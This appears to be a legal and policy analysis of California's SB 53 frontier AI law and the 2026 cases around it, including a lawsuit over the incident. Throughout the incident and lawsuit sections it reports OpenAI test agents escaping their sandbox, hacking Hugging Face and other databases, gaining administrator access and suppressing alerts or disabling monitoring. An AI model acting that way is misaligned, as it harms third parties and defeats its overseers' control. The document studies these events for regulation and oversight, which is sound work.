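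The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows a company to drop such a promise, even one in its framework, if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

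*Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, is the most detailed guide to putting the law into practice. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote it mainly to help officials make decisions, rather than to grade each company's documents. They explain the reasoning behind the law, then why each part matters and what trade-offs it involves. They conclude that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

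They identify three decisions that will shape the law for years: which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. They recommend that California build up the field of outside evaluators and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI.

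Singer and colleagues write that the approach gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. But SB 53 gives officials few ways to do this, since they can't even demand a company's unredacted framework. Singer and colleagues are also partly judging their own design. Singer helped write the 2025 report that first outlined it, and Cuéllar, a co-author, was one of that report's three leaders and has since joined Anthropic.

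The confidential summaries of risks from internal use have the same weakness. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate a risk if no outsider can check its account. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because officials could later use the written record against them. That deters a company only if it expects the deception to be discovered. Charnock and colleagues also expect each additional report on internal use to cost relatively little once a company has a system in place, but they did not estimate the staff or money required.

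The public can't yet tell how many critical safety incidents developers reported in 2026. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish an anonymized summary until 2027.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In early February 2026, about five weeks after the duty to follow a framework took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone cause significant harm through cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required extra safeguards for such a model, to stop it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s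 new AI safety law* (2026).

OpenAI answered that the framework did not require the safeguards in this case. In its release report for the model, it wrote that they were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the release report was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

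The two sides therefore disagreed about whether a high cyber rating was enough to trigger the safeguards or whether the model also had to be highly autonomous. OpenAI, citing indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, but it also said it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

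SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but has no rule for interpreting unclear wording. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the Midas Project, but they also tend to read unclear penal laws in favor of the accused, which would favor OpenAI. The act's good-faith exception wouldn't settle the question, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow a framework. Good faith might still reduce a fine, since the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

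The release report also raises the legal question of whether OpenAI materially changed its framework. OpenAI had 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons if the report added a condition that the framework lacked, but had no such duty if the report only explained what the framework already meant. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. That criticism is fair even if OpenAI's reading is correct, because a promise does little to restrain a company that can wait until the promise applies to explain what it meant.

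The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the state did not say in February which reading it thought was right. From 2028, Illinois will require auditors with access to internal records. Such an auditor could at least check how OpenAI's staff had understood the clause before the release.

### Why no report was due in July

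In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute's four categories of critical safety incident mostly support that conclusion.

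| Category in SB 53 | How it applies to the July incident |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or takes a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm | The conduct fits, but no reported harm came near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
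| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable, but probably not met |

The law defines catastrophic risk to include a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. The July incident involved both, so it was the kind of event that worried legislators. It fell outside the reporting rules mainly because it did too little damage.

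The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm. It excludes deception of the developer during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that this exclusion covered OpenAI's safety evaluation, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it. A better reason for not reporting the incident is that a model can get past a technical barrier without deceiving anyone. If the models had hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitoring, the company would have had to decide whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. It would have had difficulty concluding that it didn't, because the models had broken into another company without being told to.

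According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish instead said that relying only on the compute threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If the models had used fewer than 10^26 operations, none of SB 53's incident rules would have applied. But a lower threshold alone would not have made the incident reportable, because the injury and damage requirements would have remained.

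In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature wrote that timely incident reports would let the government respond to emerging AI capabilities that might threaten the public. The law's injury requirements work against that purpose, because the state may never hear about an event that nearly caused a disaster. Officials learned about this incident because the companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to Constantin. KQED noted that neither state nor federal officials can say how often such incidents happen at companies that don't disclose them.

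OpenAI may have had to mention the incident in a confidential summary of risks from internal use, but only if it had assessed the catastrophic risk involved. The New York and Illinois laws use the same four incident categories as California's, so neither would have required a report. New York's original bill of June 2025 might have required one, because it covered a serious failure of a developer's controls that showed an increased risk of critical harm.

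Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but did not consider the work finished. Pho reported that by September, Wiener was saying Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

### OpenAI's request in August

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed. Constantin, citing Politico, called OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

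The change would cover a model that is still in training and has not yet reached 10^26 operations.

OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The July incident would probably have qualified. Because of the word "could", the state would not have to prove that the models took any data. But the definition would leave out a model that escaped its test environment and only posted something online, as another OpenAI model had done that month. It would also leave out the hypothetical Larkfield model that altered its logs, since no third party was involved. SB 53 might cover that model once its training was complete, but OpenAI's definition would not extend that coverage to models still in training.

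### Two laws on outside auditors

Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors in 2026. Senate Bill 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. Assembly Bill 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency.

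Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 instead gives companies a reason to do so voluntarily. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that it underwent an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. Suppose Larkfield hires an approved auditor, the auditor finds its safeguards adequate, and a hospital later sues because a criminal used the model to write ransomware. Larkfield could show the jury the audit as evidence that it was careful, but the jury could still find it negligent.

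That incentive is probably strongest for companies that expect to pass an audit. A developer with weak safeguards may avoid one because a hospital's lawyers could use the auditor's criticism against the developer. The companies that volunteer for audits may therefore be the ones that need them least.

California has until May 1, 2027, to set its criteria for approving auditors under SB 813. AB 1405 will require people who conduct AI audits to register, but the registry does not have to be fully working until January 1, 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Illinois's mandatory audits begin a year earlier. The two California laws could supply better auditors for a future audit requirement, but they don't provide the systematic check that SB 53 lacks.

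### Newsom's September order

On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, directing state agencies to speed up their work on the two auditor laws. He gave them until November 16 to recommend rules on mandatory independent checks, auditors stationed inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. Like President Trump's order on state AI laws, Newsom's could direct officials but could not change a statute, so developers' duties stayed the same.

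Newsom had never presented SB 53 as complete. He had said that the law "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the recommendations with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced them on November 18. They propose that:

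- the state, rather than each company, should set baseline safety standards;
- independent testers should check models during training, development and deployment;
- companies should report more kinds of incident and have a verified plan for shutting down a model;
- the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state should have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

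Several of these ideas, including outside checks and shutdown plans, resemble parts of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Unlike SB 1047, the new recommendations would also let officials limit how companies use AI to build better AI. They also address the main complaint about SB 53, that companies write their own standards and can choose weak ones.

Newsom urged Congress to adopt the state's approach or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling". Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him in January, promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). By early December, the legislature had not amended SB 53, so its incident categories and compute threshold were unchanged.

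### When most new models fall below the threshold

SB 53's other weakness is its compute threshold. In a December statement quoted in part by backslashN, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the threshold and that many used "considerably less" computation. How this affects Anthropic's duties depends on whether it has trained any model above the threshold.

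SB 53 puts some duties on companies and others on particular models. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If it then releases an equally capable model below that threshold, most of the law's duties will not apply to that model.

| Duty | Large developer that has also trained a model above 10^26 | Developer that has never started one |
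|---|---|---|
| Framework | Must publish and follow one, but needs to cover only its frontier models | None |
| Release report | None for the smaller model | None |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | None for the smaller model | None |
| Incident reports | None for the smaller model | None |
| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Applies to its frontier models | None |
| Whistleblower protection under SB 53 | Covers violations of the act and dangers from its frontier models | None |

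Suppose Larkfield has released a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. A year later, better methods let it train a more capable one with 5 × 10^25. Larkfield must report on the older model when it deploys a substantially modified version, but it can release the newer one without a report. If the newer model deceives Larkfield's engineers, Larkfield doesn't have to tell the state. Larkfield could fill part of the gap by promising in its own framework to treat all highly capable models alike. It would then arguably have to keep that promise, though it could withdraw it.

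The word "most" leaves room for some of Anthropic's models to exceed the threshold. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement is consistent with the company's Mythos and Fable models using more than 10^26 operations. If any of them did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer and must still have a framework. Nesov also offered a rough calculation that makes the threshold look less outdated. If an early version of Fable needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods introduced since then are worth about three times as much computation, then matching it today would take:

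(3 × 10^26) ÷ 3 = 10^26

Both inputs are guesses. If they are roughly right, the most capable models still reach the threshold, but the law does not cover slightly less capable ones. Another round of improvements of the same size would let a developer match that version of Fable with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. AI laboratories usually keep their training compute confidential for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's disclosure had a downside, IT之家 reported. If a company releases a powerful model without the report SB 53 requires, an official may not be able to tell whether the company broke the law or the model was exempt.

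### Other ways to decide which models count

The simplest change would be to lower the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends. The company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. But if methods kept improving threefold every year, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years. The legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the law would cover more and more ordinary models along with the dangerous ones.

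McCandlish also said that regulation should consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, according to IT之家. A capability test would address the danger more directly. For example, a state could extend the reporting duties to any model that passes a set test of expert help with pathogens, however little computation its training took. But a developer can't run the test until it has at least a partly trained model, and it would need a reason to run the test honestly. The state could use a low compute threshold to decide which companies must test, and then use the results to decide which models carry the heavier duties. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues suggested using compute as a first filter in a similar way.

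Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use loss and other measurements to set common voluntary limits, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computation, so a developer couldn't avoid a limit by training more efficiently. But Kaplan pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Because two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do, loss alone would probably make a poor legal test.

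Money offers a trigger that doesn't depend on technical measurements. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists several signs of a large AI company:

- a valuation above $10 billion, if AI is a substantial part of its value or operations;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
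- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products or services;
- AI training that uses more than 10^26 operations;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

Investment and spending figures would identify investor-funded laboratories with little revenue, which SB 53 exempts from its heaviest duties. These figures are also easier to check than training compute, because companies already keep financial records for other purposes. The separate clause on whether a company controls systems with frontier capabilities matters because a spending test alone could cover a large bank that builds only small models. The FRONTIER Act in Congress also counts AI spending, but only to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties.

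### The bills of December 7

On December 7, California legislators introduced several bills based on the November recommendations. Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1) would rewrite SB 53 as the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), which endorses the bill, says it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25, treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and strengthen enforcement. AB 1 would also station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). An auditor on site every day could notice a skipped test or an escaped model without waiting for the company to report it.

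Senate Bill 27, by state senator Josh Becker, would go much further. According to Mowshowitz, it includes limits on the share of computing power a company may devote to AI research, minimum spending on safety and security, and a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. The state could also limit how fast capabilities advance. Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office currently enforces SB 53, sponsors both bills.

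A California law usually takes effect the January after it passes, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally start in January 2028. Legislators could add an urgency clause to make it start sooner, but Moses notes that a bill with such a clause needs a two-thirds vote. Stricter rules would also be harder to defend in court. California can now answer a Commerce Clause challenge by pointing out that developers already publish most of what SB 53 requires. It could not use that defense for a cap on research computing, which would change how a company develops models for customers in every state.

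## November 2026: suing a developer under general state law

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He used two older statutes that were not written for AI, because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face and sets no standard for how a company contains the models it tests. If he wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which SB 53 does not clearly empower any official to do.

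### What the state alleges

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of knowingly developing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state still has to prove these allegations.

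Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. He says that in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents (models working on their own) had left their test environment and were misusing other organizations' resources. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report from Headwaters Wire, gives the state's figures as about 700 agents and 17,600 hostile actions. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

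According to the state, OpenAI's agents also attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign governments' health record databases, and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's critical systems. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state also accuses OpenAI of deceiving people about its precautions. The company had assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure, isolated environments. Bonta says OpenAI broke its own policies, including, according to Headwaters Wire, a commitment to continuous monitoring in its Preparedness Framework. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress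 alerts and disable monitoring.

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications.

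OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes a longer statement listing the company's actions since July: it published a technical report and an independent report it had commissioned, notified affected organizations, strengthened safeguards on its research systems, and set up a process for finding and disclosing misaligned behavior.

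### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and any one of the three is enough for a violation. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court allowed a suit under this law over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated the statements as commercial speech, which has less First Amendment protection. OpenAI's assurances about its test environments are similar because they also described the company's own operations in a way that could influence customers.

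The Unfair Competition Law covers more subjects than SB 53's ban on false statements and lacks that ban's good-faith exception. It also has no compute threshold, so it would apply even if the models in the July test had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Bonta does not appear to have sued under SB 53 itself. The caption of his complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and neither Boone nor Smalley reports an SB 53 claim. He could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on the violation of another law. If the Preparedness Framework counts as a frontier AI framework, breaking it would violate SB 53 and so could violate the Unfair Competition Law.

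OpenAI might argue that the legislature chose disclosure over mandatory safeguards and that a judge should respect that choice. But in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's highest court distinguished between permitting conduct and merely failing to prohibit it. A business is safe from an unfairness claim only if another law permits what it did or bars the suit, and SB 53 does not permit careless testing.

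California's Civil Code defines a public nuisance as something that injures health or interferes with people's use of their property, and that affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at once. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. Bonta's theory is that OpenAI's testing endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

The state wants an injunction, an order ending the nuisance, restitution for people and organizations that lost money, and the surrender of any profits from the practices. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If the court counted only 80 losses of control, the penalty would be small:

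80 × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $400,000

Penalties for misleading statements could be far larger. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court counted individual marketing communications about a medical implant as separate violations and upheld penalties of about $302 million.

### A development rule made by a judge

If the judge finds for the state, the order might require OpenAI to keep its test environments off the internet, monitor its agents continuously, report every escape to the attorney general and pay for an outside monitor. These would all be rules on development, stricter than those in SB 53.

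OpenAI may already do some of this. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company wrote that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access. It could argue that this makes an order unnecessary, or agree in a settlement to make the practice binding. Bonta has negotiated safety commitments from OpenAI before. When he reviewed its corporate restructuring in 2025, he secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

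No federal statute expressly prevents a California judge from issuing such an order. If Congress adopted one of the 2026 proposals, the result would depend on the terms of the order:

| Term of the order | White House framework | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop making misleading safety claims | Survives | Survives | Probably survives |
| Isolate test environments and monitor agents | Unclear | Probably survives | Probably survives |
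| Report escapes and pay for an outside monitor | Unclear | Probably survives | Unclear |

An order about test environments would bring two of the White House's principles into conflict, because it would regulate AI development by enforcing a generally applicable law. The framework does not resolve this conflict. Its proposed protection for developers whose models other people misuse would not help OpenAI, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

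The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June is clearer. It covers only laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, and the Unfair Competition Law applies to car dealers and gyms as much as to AI companies. OpenAI's best argument would be that the judge's order, unlike the statute behind it, is written specifically for AI development. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a medical-device case, the Supreme Court did treat duties imposed through lawsuits as state "requirements" that Congress had preempted. But in *Sprietsma*, the boat-engine case, it read "law or regulation" as not covering common-law claims, partly because the statute had a separate clause preserving them. The June draft also expressly exempts generally applicable laws, so the order should survive.

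The FRONTIER Act has a similar exemption, but it would bar "new substantive obligations" on incident reporting and outside audits. OpenAI could argue that a duty to report escapes or pay for a monitor is such an obligation. Isolating a test environment is not on the bill's list of preempted subjects, so that requirement, the most intrusive in the order, might be safer from preemption than the reporting and monitoring duties. If Congress displaced SB 53, the state could no longer use a breach of it to show that a practice was unlawful, so Bonta has some reason to build his case without it.

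### The nonprofits' suit

Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits also rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026).

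The nonprofits' case is much harder to win. Private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice, while the attorney general doesn't have to show such a loss. The nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can qualify by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission.

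The remedy is a bigger problem for the nonprofits. They want a judge to halt the work of five companies because of a disaster that hasn't happened, whereas Bonta can point to a completed attack and ask for precautions against another. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone can sue to stop such a disaster in advance. California courts may also decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex questions of economic policy, as an appeals court did in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a dispute over how a health plan paid its providers. A judge can't determine from an executive's general warning which models to stop or what would make it safe to resume. A halt would also conflict with either House bill, since both let developers release models that meet federal conditions.

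### Inquiries by other attorneys general

Republican officials have used general law against OpenAI too. In early August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a coalition of 15 states demanding answers about the July attack, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that the group told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that the company may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. According to Forkast, the states include Texas, Florida and Utah, and the records they want kept include those on testing procedures and unreleased models.

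Alabama went further on August 24, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to OpenAI, citing a power in the state's code on deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the attack. PPC Land (2026) reports that the case is about ChatGPT, but its claims also include deceptive practices and public nuisance, along with negligence.

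None of these states has a frontier AI law, but their attorneys general can investigate how a company in San Francisco tests its models. The 36 attorneys general who opposed preemption in 2025 also defended their power to apply existing laws to AI, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). A federal law that displaced only state frontier AI laws would leave that power in place.

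### Vague duties and hindsight

A developer can read SB 53 before it starts training, but OpenAI had no statute defining "unfair" for a test environment, and California's courts still disagree about how to define unfairness in consumer cases. The objection that OpenAI lacked notice is strongest against penalties for past conduct. It is weaker against an injunction, which would have to state clearly what OpenAI must do from then on, and against the deception claim, which depends on what the company itself said.

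Hindsight is a related problem, because precautions look obvious once a system has failed. OpenAI said its models got into Hugging Face partly through a previously unknown software flaw. Bonta replies that the attack was foreseeable, since OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and had signs of escapes weeks earlier. The dispute could turn on OpenAI's internal records. The hindsight objection is weak if employees saw the agents escaping and let the tests continue, but much stronger if the signs were a few lines in an enormous log.

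OpenAI could also argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models being tested, or on prompt instructions to restrain them. But common practice isn't always a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for not equipping its tugs with working radios, even though few competitors did, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. That was a negligence case, but a California judge deciding what is unfair could reason the same way.

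### One state's court and a stretched nuisance law

A California judge's order would affect models that people use across the country. This objection is weaker against this suit than against SB 53's coverage of distant developers, because OpenAI is based in San Francisco and the order would bind only OpenAI. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer in Texas, would have a better defense. California would have to show that Larkfield's testing harmed Californians. The Supreme Court also held in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a state may not punish a company in order to change what it lawfully does in other states.

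Several such orders would be more worrying, because they could conflict. An Alabama court might require human monitors while a California court allowed automated monitoring and set different reporting rules. Unlike the three legislatures, judges in separate cases would have no common text to follow. Their orders could create a worse patchwork than the state statutes that companies complain about.

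Nuisance law developed around problems such as blocked roads and polluted water. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them. California courts have been more favorable to the state. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. Bonta's claim avoids the Oklahoma court's concern about control because OpenAI was still running the models when they attacked, which makes the claim closer to a traditional case about a factory that lets chemicals escape. He may have more trouble showing harm to a considerable number of people, since much of his case concerns an attack on a single company. He will need the other incidents to show a wider danger.

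The suit could also discourage companies from disclosing accidents. Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own reports and on the incident count it gave his office. He answers that the company disclosed too little and refused to describe every incident it knew of. But a rival that has had similar accidents and has no duty to report them may now keep them quiet.
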